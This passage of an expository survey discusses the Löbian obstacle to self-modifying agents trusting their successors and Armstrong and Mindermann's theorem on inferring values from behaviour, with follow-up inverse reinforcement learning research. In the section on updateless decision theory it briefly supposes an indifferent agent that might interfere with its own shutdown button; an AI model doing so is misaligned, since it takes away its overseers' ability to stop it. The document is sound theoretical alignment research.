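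The premise that agents trust through proof is easy to overlook because it is part of the model of an agent. Löb's theorem is about formal systems, so it limits an agent's trust only if that trust has to take the form of a theorem.

### Keeping proof and changing something else

The simplest response is to let the parent and successor use different systems. Let T+1 be T with the added principle that whatever T proves is true. A parent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, but this successor can approve only agents with still weaker systems. Starting with a taller stack of such principles only delays the problem. Even if the stack is infinitely tall, each generation has to move to a lower level, and any such descent provably ends after finitely many steps.

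Each generation also loses some mathematical ability. In one mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a hydra that keeps growing new ones. For any particular height, the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that the player always beats a hydra of that height. They don't prove this for all heights at once, but they do if we add the principle that their theorems are true.

Marcello Herreshoff found a chain of systems that never gets weaker. The nth system trusts its successor if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. An agent can check this condition for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n, which prevents the trust from turning into the kind that Löb's theorem rules out. However, an agent in this chain can prove that the condition fails for some n, so it believes that set theory is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. This solution therefore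 keeps proof and approval but gives up soundness.

Fallenstein's method, called parametric polymorphism, limits how far an agent's trust in its successor extends. It adds a symbol κ to the system, standing for a whole number about which the agent knows nothing else. Under a new axiom, if κ is above zero, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The agent's goal is to keep the world safe for κ steps. If its successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, which is enough because the successor starts one step later.

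This system is consistent, since the axiom has no effect when κ is 0, and if the system is true for one value of κ, it is true for the next. So κ can be as large as we like, and every generation can use the same system. But the agent has no assurance about what happens after step κ, which it accepts only because its goal doesn't extend that far. It is also unclear what κ would mean to a real agent.

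Some limit on an agent's trust in its successors may be good. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. If it can prove that its successor will ensure this happens, it can leave the button alone today. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

A more recent proposal gives up direct safety. In *Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025, James Payor considers a program that is offered either chocolate or a successor program. It should accept the chocolate, and it should accept a wide range of successors as long as every later program in the chain would accept chocolate too. If the program accepts a successor only when T proves that the whole chain will accept chocolate, it can't accept itself. T would have to prove that it never proves this about a program that refuses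 chocolate, and by Löb's theorem it could do so only if it were inconsistent.

Payor changes what the program has to prove. A program now counts as good if it accepts chocolate and T proves that every successor it accepts is good. To accept itself, the program has to show the trivial claim that whenever T proves a successor good, T proves it good. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a claim about what T proves, and logicians know how to make such definitions precise. A commenter worried that different ways of doing so would produce programs that distrusted one another, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the versions are equivalent.

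We can infer that every program in the chain will accept chocolate, but only by assuming that T's proofs are correct. The program never makes this inference. It approves successors because they will have proofs, without establishing that what they prove is true. Payor calls the method brittle, and it still rejects some successors that seem harmless, such as one that acts on a proof that a proof of goodness exists. But the method does show that it is possible to require proof and still approve successors.

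### The dispute over whether to require proof

Yudkowsky did not think a realistic AI would decide everything by formal proof. He presented the work as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and explained that he and Herreshoff used formal logic because it came with standard tools for reasoning about itself. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join the research, likewise explains that logicians had studied self-reference thoroughly and that probability theory had no comparable tools. Convenience justifies starting with a model, but it isn't evidence that trust has to come from proof.

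Yudkowsky also had a more substantial reason, which was to avoid a separate risk of catastrophe each time an agent modified itself. If an agent makes a billion changes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, its chance of getting through them all is about 37%. Testing a program on sample problems can rarely show that a risk is anywhere near that small. Proofs don't accumulate risk this way, because if the axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them. Changes to code also happen inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for proof to be feasible. Soares and Fallenstein add that engineers already use formal methods for software that has to be extremely reliable, such as autopilots.

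In online discussions, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, objected that the case for studying Löb's theorem was too abstract. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into the obstacle, and engineers already verify complicated programs. An agent could restrict itself to changes that are easy to check, for instance by sorting the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and verifying that no path leads from the present group to a bad one. Another critic wanted to abandon proof and have the parent simulate its successor to see how it behaves.

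Fallenstein replied that checking one change at a time is not enough. The agent will build an agent that builds another, and the millionth may depend on principles that the first can't understand. The first agent therefore needs a general argument that each generation will approve only safe successors, but Löb's theorem blocks that argument. As for human reasoning, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a digital copy of his own brain making billions of small changes to itself. The copy would either end up with different values or stop early because it couldn't be confident enough to continue. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to get enough confidence for most of the changes.

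This is a good argument for requiring very high confidence, but a weaker one for requiring proof, because the total risk can stay small even if no single step is certain. A commenter on Payor's post suggested reducing the permitted risk with each generation. If the first successor is allowed a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure, the next 1 in 4,000, and so on, the total risk over endless generations is at most 1 in 1,000. The agents would have to keep becoming more reliable and estimate their own reliability correctly. Payor answered that we would need a reason to trust the probabilities. That is true, but someone who relies on proof also needs a reason to trust the axioms, including those that describe the agent's hardware and surroundings.

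Fallenstein's claim was also about the methods known at the time, so later research could weaken it. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Demski also thinks an agent is better described as maximising expected value than as proving every action safe. On this view, researchers should prove safety properties of the whole system under reasonable assumptions and then check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

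### Trust based on probability

Stuart Armstrong had pointed towards this approach in 2013 when he observed, as Demski and colleagues recount, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can expect a similar agent's confident beliefs to be mostly true without becoming confident of everything. This removes an obstacle to trust but does not show that an agent has good grounds for it, and Armstrong did not go on to prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

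Soares and Fallenstein warned a year later that many of the difficulties Gödel found in logic carry over to early probabilistic systems. Consider an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly, and let X be the sentence "This agent gives X a probability below one half". The agent can't consistently give X any probability. If it gives one half or more, it knows that X is false and should give 0. If it gives less than one half, it knows that X is true and should give 1. In 2013 Paul Christiano and his co-authors avoided the contradiction by letting an agent know its probabilities as precisely as it likes but never exactly. The example is compatible with Armstrong's observation, which was only about Löb's theorem, but it shows that switching to probability doesn't remove every problem of self-reference.

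Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein later developed reflective oracles, which let agents that use probability have hypotheses about themselves and one another. Such an oracle can foresee the result of any computation, including one that consults the oracle. *Seeking Collaborators* objects that a computer with this ability seems impossible, and that it is easy to trust someone if you can foresee everything they will do. A theorem based on reflective oracles would therefore drop the requirement of proof only by also dropping the assumption that the trusted agent is unpredictable.

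Logical induction (2016), the algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved statements, doesn't need an oracle. It treats probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk. In the long run, it also has a form of self-trust. Given that its future self will assign a statement a probability of 70%, it assigns the statement about 70% now. This is close to what the parent needed from line 2.

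But the guarantee applies only in the long run. The algorithm can make mistakes before its beliefs settle, and Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything. This matters more for an agent that can rewrite itself than for one that only makes predictions, because a bad modification, unlike a bad forecast, may leave the agent unable to correct its mistakes. Sam Eisenstat has proved a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, which Demski hopes to improve on.

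### Fairness and updateless agents

*Understanding Trust* (Demski et al., 2025) contains tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper's terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. An agent can also trust people in this sense, and one that trusted its users would not want to change their decision to shut it down.

Their model describes an agent by its policy, which assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in a certain way to another observation. Each self-modification has an imitation that looks the same from the outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also go through the motions without rewiring anything. To get the agent's effective policy, we replace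 each self-modification with its imitation and write the responses it would have forced directly into the policy.

The fairness assumption is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Some assumption like this is needed, because otherwise the world could punish agents for not modifying themselves. A fair world can punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. The assumption is still restrictive, because people often rewrite a program to make the same decisions with less computing power, and a fair world doesn't reward that.

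Demski and colleagues also assume that the agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the standard example, Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads.

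If the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $10, so under the two most popular decision theories you should refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100, or $45, so an updateless agent pays. An agent that follows one of the popular theories could gain by binding itself to pay before the toss, so it has a motive to modify itself. Demski and colleagues count this against those theories, since a theory that recommends switching to another is in a sense inconsistent. They treat tiling as a requirement for decision theories, whereas someone who reads the Löbian obstacle as ruling out trust treats tiling as the premise to reject.

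### Two versions of the theory

UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, compares whole policies and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. By its tiling theorem, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because every policy with self-modifications has the same effective policy as one without any, and by fairness the two are equally good. But the agent may be indifferent and modify itself anyway, just as a neutral agent might interfere with its shutdown button if it loses nothing by doing so.

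Another reason Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying is that the agent settles everything it will ever do in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. No powerful agent could work like that, because it would have to do some of its thinking as situations arose.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect because it chooses one action at a time, while uncertain about what it will do in other situations. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to having pressed red on the other turn, then pressing red is worth $5q and pressing green is worth $10(1 − q). Whenever q is above two thirds,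 it presses red, although pressing green twice would earn twice as much as pressing red twice. An agent that expected such situations would have a reason to become a UDT 1.1 agent.

To prove that UDT 1.0 tiles, Demski and colleagues assume that these situations never arise. They require that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions, taken separately, also looks at least as good to the agent. The agent in the button example violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is better overall but each green press looks worse. Given this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modification.

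They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable". It comes too close to assuming the conclusion. The agent trusts its other decisions because the theorem assumes that it thinks they are good, not because of how it makes them.

### What replaced the coordination assumption

Their final theorem replaces the two assumptions with five more specific ones. The one they call Limited Self-Modification restricts each self-modification to changing exactly one response, and the new response can't be a further self-modification. Suppose the agent is considering a modification that would force it to respond to some later situation with r. The proof then goes as follows:

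1. Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as imitating the modification while already being disposed to respond with r. This is a more detailed version of the fairness assumption.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best pair of actions the agent could name, with one action for now and one for later.
3. The best pair is worth no more than taking the best action now and leaving the later action described only as "whichever belongs to the best pair". The paper calls this Faith in Joint Argmax.
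4. The later action in the best pair is the one that looks best when the agent considers the later situation by itself. This is the new coordination assumption.
5. The agent already knows that it will choose whatever looks best in the later situation, so saying so adds nothing.
6. The modification is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent unmodified.

This theorem is much more compatible with unpredictability than the one for UDT 1.1. The agent knows the rule it will follow but not which action the rule will select, and it trusts its later decision by reasoning about that rule.

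The new assumptions also need defending. Demski and colleagues admit that the limits on self-modification are severe. They expect to relax these limits but think some will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the effects of a permanent change in a finite time. The coordination assumption in line 4 still excludes the button example, in which an agent that expects to press red considers red best when it looks at either turn by itself, even though pressing green on both turns is best.

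They identify line 3 as another weakness. The agent need not know which later action is best, but it must estimate that action's value at least as highly as if it did. They compare this to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what it is. They concede that this nearly violates the Vingean principle, which was their reason for moving beyond UDT 1.1. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations, which brings back the problems with self-reference. Christiano's framework could handle those without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

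### Agents with limited time to think

A more realistic theorem would cover agents that can't work out all the consequences of what they know. Demski and colleagues want to base one on logical induction. But logical induction doesn't fit easily with updateless decision theory, because an updateless agent keeps relying on the beliefs it started with, and a logical inductor's first beliefs are nearly arbitrary.

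They would like such an agent to use what it learns unless it has a good reason not to, and they illustrate this by changing the example with Omega. The coin now has an unknown bias, and Omega shows you several practice tosses. Suppose that when the coin lands tails, Omega considers what you would have done after seeing those same tosses. You should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and pay. UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both cases. Nobody has yet shown how to make an agent treat the results of its own thinking in the same way.

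One difficulty is defining what such an agent observes. Its beliefs change as it thinks, even if nothing new happens around it, so Demski and colleagues treat its entire state of belief as the observation. But a logical inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many statements at a time, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any of the statements themselves. In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed extra rules for such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more rules would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, though they expect the theorem to be "still woefully unrealistic".

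The choice of decision theory is also open to dispute. In *coherent care*, from February 2026, Demski repeatedly mentions friends who are not convinced by updateless decision theory. A proof that updateless agents trust themselves may matter as little to them as the Löbian obstacle does to someone who never thought that agents should act only on proof. Demski does not think the theory is perfect either. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary that Demski last edited in May 2026, acknowledges that an updateless agent "in some senses, does not learn", because it always uses its original probabilities. The summary proposes letting some of those probabilities change without updating fully on the evidence.

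## Inferring values from behaviour and the choice to add an assumption

Researchers responded to the Löbian obstacle by changing their model of an agent. Armstrong and Mindermann, however, concluded from their theorem that any set of goals fits any behaviour that inferring goals requires a normative assumption. This is an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and it can't be learned by watching people. On this view, the theorem refutes the premise that goals can be inferred without such an assumption, so the remedy is to add one.

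The theorem matters for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of these methods. Researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

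Most of these methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. But many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses it. A method that assumes the student planned well might infer that the student wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it.

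### Any goals fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner–reward pair. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner, p, is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

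Suppose somebody picks cake over salad at the lunch counter, but picks salad when ordering a day ahead. They may prefer salad but give in when they can see the cake, or they may prefer cake but order salad ahead because their colleagues see the order form.

According to the theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns this person's policy. With that planner, the lunch orders are consistent with a love of salad, a hatred of both dishes, or a wish to collect stamps.

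Watching the person for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The problem is therefore worse than two ambiguities that researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward changes neither the best action nor the person's preferences, so it does no harm. Several reward functions can also recommend the same actions in one environment, but an observer who knows that the person chooses perfectly can often tell them apart by watching the person in other environments.

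A Bayesian also cannot infer a reward function from behaviour by assigning prior probabilities to reward functions alone. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function depends on the planner, so the calculation needs prior probabilities for planners too, and choosing those is itself an assumption.

### Half of the worst possible regret

Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy, judged by the person's true reward function. In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that if a machine has no information about the true reward function, any policy it follows has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to inferring preferences.

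Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. Its negative, −R, ranks all policies in the opposite order. For any policy, the regrets under R and −R add up to that gap, so at least one of them is at least half the gap.

If a robot has to bring the person cake or salad, its largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when it brings a dish worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Always bringing cake risks that regret, whereas tossing a coin keeps the expected regret to at most 1, and no policy has a better guarantee.

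A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought this part added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues. The reviewer advised emphasising the paper's other claim, that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

### Five explanations of one lunch

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the planner that ignores its input would survive a preference for simple explanations over complicated ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Such a preference is usually enough to get around theorems of this kind, but they construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy and are very simple to describe. The table applies these pairs to the lunch orders, along with a sensible pair and its reverse. Rewards are listed for salad first, then cake.

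| Pair | Rewards at the counter | Rewards when ordering ahead | Planner | What a robot serving these rewards brings to the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | follows the rewards when ordering ahead, but takes cake when it is in view | salad |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | produces this behaviour whatever the rewards | either |
| Greedy | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | takes the highest immediate reward | cake |
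| Anti-greedy | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | takes the lowest immediate reward | salad |
| Sensible, reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | treats every reward as its negative, then plans like the sensible planner | cake |

All five pairs predict the same lunches. The indifferent pair describes someone who wants nothing, the greedy pair someone who never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair someone who always does the worst thing. The reversed pair describes someone who dislikes salad and perversely orders it ahead, but at the counter happens to be tempted into choosing what they prefer.

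### What they prove about simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. They then show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.
2. Apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the behaviour.
3. Add a few lines of code that turn the behaviour into one of the degenerate pairs.
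4. If these operations add at most c bits, the degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest.

Two changes of sign likewise turn the sensible pair into its reverse, so their complexities also differ by at most c.

This depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and the programs for all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which these operations add at most c bits, for some intuitively small c. The result follows almost at once from that definition. Ordinary languages probably meet it, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop, but the paper does not estimate c.

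The size of c matters more than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit. A pair ten bits longer than another therefore starts out about a thousand times less probable.

### What they argue without proof

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the degenerate pairs are also simpler than the sensible one, and they give three arguments for this but don't prove it.

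The sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planning would have to give the size of this effect for every product.

Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary, so choosing a sensible pair involves many decisions that the behaviour doesn't settle. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to well-known puzzles about risk, and some change their minds after hearing an opposing argument.

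Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that extracts preferences from behaviour.

A reviewer complained that the draft did not justify its assumption that the sensible pair contains much information beyond the behaviour. After Armstrong and Mindermann replied, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

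### Kokotajlo's objection

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected, in an online exchange with Armstrong, that the paper's results are compatible with the sensible pair being the simplest of all. A program for a degenerate pair has to generate the person's behaviour, and the shortest way to do that might be to calculate it from what the person wants and how they plan. In that case the degenerate pair's program contains the sensible pair plus a few extra lines, so a search for the simplest pair finds the sensible one first.

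He thought the three arguments missed this possibility. The sensible pair may be very complex, because human behaviour is complex, and still be the simplest pair that produces that behaviour. The pair contains information that the behaviour lacks, but so does any way of generating the behaviour. For example, the instruction "write a million nines" contains information about English spelling that the nines do not, yet it is much shorter than they are. The long search for a procedure doesn't rule out this possibility either, since physicists have also worked for a long time without finishing.

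Kokotajlo also argued that the reasoning would prove too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and we can construct degenerate explanations of this kind, such as a law that produces the actual history of the universe whatever the initial conditions. Such a law is only slightly more complex than the shortest program for that history, yet few people conclude that physicists should stop preferring simple theories.

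### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to predicting what a person does. Dividing the behaviour into wants and mistakes is a further step. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict what happens, but somebody with unlimited data about a person would still have to decide how to divide the person's behaviour.

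Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, for example if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. Armstrong's argument is stronger here, because the policy in his model already includes what the person would do in every other circumstance, and the choice between pairs still remains open.

Armstrong's main argument was about mistakes. From the sensible pair we can calculate how far the person falls short of their goals in every situation. The degenerate pairs make this shortfall the same everywhere, so they tell us nothing interesting about it. He compared the pairs to two compressed files, one of which unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. The file with two pictures must be larger, unless the second picture is easy to derive from the first. Kokotajlo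 replied that they disagreed about exactly this exception. Armstrong accepted that a simple derivation might exist, but thought it less likely because nobody had found one.

That evidence is weak, because a procedure can be short to state but impossible to carry out. For example, if Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, the instruction "Find the shortest program that produces this behaviour, and read the person's mistakes off it" would work, but nobody could follow it for a human being.

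So the conjecture remains unproved, though it is probably true. Kokotajlo said that the paper had failed to rule out the opposite hypothesis, but that he didn't believe it. He expected that once we understand the brain, the simplest account of a person will have many components, with room for debate about which are wants and which are shortcomings. Another participant made the related point that if many pairs are about as complex as the right one, it would be a coincidence if the right one were the simplest.

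### Simplicity can't choose a sign

The reversed pair is a stronger argument against relying on simplicity, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Kokotajlo objected that every theory has a counterpart with two added changes that cancel out, and that a search for simplicity finds the version without them. But a reversed pair need not contain any added changes. A programmer can describe somebody's aims as benefits to increase or as costs to reduce, and neither version is reliably shorter. If we then mistake the costs for rewards, we conclude that the person hates everything they pursue.

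Physics also has pairs of descriptions that give the same predictions. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" for electric charge throughout would change no prediction, so physicists can use either convention. But a robot that acts on somebody's rewards has to get their sign right.

Simplicity alone is therefore not enough, but this argument shows only that we need one more bit of information, namely whether people tend to pursue or avoid what they want. Armstrong conceded that two bits would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But he expected other, almost equally degenerate pairs to replace them, and thought that excluding those too would amount to describing the right pair by hand. How much we have to assume depends on whether he is right about that, which nobody has proved.

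Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't clearly help. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the behaviour itself, since its planner never uses the rewards. Kokotajlo thought that such a measure suits finite minds better, and that the sensible pair might still score better on it.

### Four premises

The case against inferring values from behaviour uses at least four premises:

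- Behaviour only: the sole evidence is what the person does or would do.
- Free planners: any rule that turns rewards into behaviour may be the person's planner.
- Planner–reward form: the person has a reward function and a planner.
- Simplicity only: when several pairs fit, nothing except simplicity favours one over another.

Together, the premises rule out a method that reliably finds the person's true reward function. "Free planners" and "Simplicity only" are unusual premises because each excludes assumptions that we might otherwise make. Rejecting either one means adding an assumption, so people can describe the same response as rejecting a premise or as adding an assumption.

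### Using shared judgements

Armstrong and Mindermann reject only Simplicity. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a small set of these assumptions and let a machine infer the rest from data.

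In a talk, Armstrong suggested that such a set might let machines use findings from psychology, which already classifies many behaviours as biases. He guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest. He also described how programmers add assumptions without noticing. If a clickbait filter removes an article that a programmer thinks is obviously fine, the programmer treats this as a bug and fixes it. The fix puts the programmer's own values into the system, and it works as well as it does because people's values are similar.

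This proposal is in tension with the argument for the conjecture. If judgements about mistakes vary between cultures, that supports the claim that the sensible pair is complex, but it also means that somebody has to decide whose judgements to use. People might well disagree about the lunch orders. Some would say that the order placed in advance reveals what the person really wants, and others that the choice at the counter does.

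### Looking inside the person

Another response is to reject the premise Behaviour only. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits both goals, though they are opposites. We could tell them apart by checking whether her calculation uses the cards or Bob's manner.

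To infer an agent's values from how it calculates its actions, we have to know what each part of the calculation represents. Armstrong showed a diagram of a simple agent in which knowledge and preferences both feed into action. If we erase the labels, we can swap knowledge and preferences without changing anything else. He concluded that knowing an agent's structure rules out a great many explanations of its behaviour but does not come close to identifying the right one.

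### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, assuming that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption is not enough, because somebody who always maximises a reward function behaves exactly like somebody who always minimises its negative. They therefore tested two further assumptions: that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

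The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around a grid, some of which were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network modelled how the agents planned, and each method had 8,000 examples of behaviour. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the method assumes about the planner | Average score |
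|---|---|
| It is optimal | 67.0 |
| It takes better actions with higher probability | 79.7 |
| The observer can learn it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| It is close to optimal, and the observer learns the rest | 86.4 |
| The observer learns it together with the rewards, with no starting point | 2.6 |

In a result directly relevant to the theorem, the method with no starting point was the best at predicting behaviour but nearly the worst at finding out what the agent wanted. When the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 62.0% for the method that had seen known rewards.

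Learning the planner also lowered the score when the agent was optimal, from 98.1 with an exact model of its planning to 86.9 with the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, and that designers would need to combine data with existing knowledge about human biases for the foreseeable future.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid the loss by leaving out the planner. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. They prove that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, no method could do better with the same behaviour. One condition is that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples.

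On the grid tasks that Shah and colleagues devised, the network came close to the maximum score for every kind of agent. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm gestured towards where an object should go but never picked it up. After training on 1,280 tasks, the network inferred rewards good enough for a second robot to move the object 82% of the way to the goal. A robot trained on the true rewards moved it 90% of the way, and methods that imitated the gestures did not move it any closer to the goal.

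The simulator supplied the known rewards in these experiments. For human beings, somebody would have to judge what the people in the training examples wanted, and that judgement would be a normative assumption supplied as data. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to rewards that researchers have to estimate.

Sometimes the judgement is easy. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. Assuming this goal, the researchers could infer what the players believed about the best direction to serve.

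### Assuming a planner that behaviour can't test

The most common way to reject Free planners is to assume that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better actions with higher probability according to a fixed formula. Even a perfect fit to a person's behaviour is no evidence for this assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, some reward function makes the formula fit. Rawat and Rust construct such a reward function by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability.

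Even when the assumption is true, it leaves some ambiguity. Suppose someone chooses cake because they like having energy an hour later. An observer could instead assign the reward to eating cake and subtract it from having energy. Both accounts predict the same choices as long as cake always has the same effect, but they can predict different choices if the cafe introduces a cake without sugar. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour identifies rewards only up to shifts of this kind, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much larger classes of situations and actions.

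*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one example, that a machine can act severely against people's interests if it even slightly confuses what they want with what they use to get it.

Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observers can remove most of this ambiguity by watching the same person in a second environment where actions have sufficiently different effects. This works only if the observer assumes the right planner. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, later work showed that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards.

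### Accepting several answers

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that nobody will ever completely eliminate the ambiguity about the reward function or the errors in the assumed planner, except perhaps in very narrow settings. They work out which reward functions remain possible under each common assumption about planners, and how far a person can depart from that assumption before the inferences go wrong. The ambiguity matters less for imitating a person than for learning the person's real aims.

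Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, respond by dropping the requirement to find a single reward function. They propose keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the action whose worst possible loss across those functions is smallest.

In the lunch example, suppose that the person's choice at the counter is never more than 0.5 worse than the alternative. Salad may then be better than cake by up to 0.5, while cake may be better than salad by up to 2. A robot that brings cake 80% of the time has an expected regret of at most 0.4, since 0.8 × 0.5 and 0.2 × 2 are both 0.4. With no assumption about the planner, the best guarantee was 1. The calculation doesn't show that the assumption is true. If the person is giving in to a temptation that they bitterly regret, salad may be better by more than 0.5, and the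 robot's expected regret could then exceed 0.4.

Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the smallest worst-case loss may still be too large to accept. People must then collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee.

### Doubting that there is a reward function

One can also reject Planner–reward form. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values have no common scale. If he was right, the true utility function that a machine tries to estimate doesn't exist. The essay applies this to designs like the off-switch game, in which the machine is uncertain about a person's utility function but assumes they have one.

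A reward function can't represent the preferential gap between accountancy and the circus, because it gives each career a number and so must rank one above the other or make them exactly equal.

In the discussion after Armstrong's talk, the researcher Daniel Filan raised a different doubt, that the model counts almost anything that influences decisions as a preference, while the ordinary notion of a preference is richer. Armstrong agreed that researchers need a richer notion.

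Even a better description of people would not remove the need for a normative assumption. Suppose psychologists replaced the planner and the reward function with a dozen components, including habits, ideals, fears and loyalties. A machine meant to help someone would still have to respect some of these and treat others as obstacles, and the person's behaviour would not determine which.

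## The view that the result survives weaker premises

A theorist who gives up a premise usually hopes to escape the theorem's conclusion. The researcher John Wentworth argues in an online post, *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, that this often gains little. A mathematician must choose a precise setting to prove anything, and usually chooses one that keeps the theorem simple. Wentworth calls the premises that only describe this setting boilerplate, and thinks that we can usually relax them and get a slightly weaker theorem with the same central idea.

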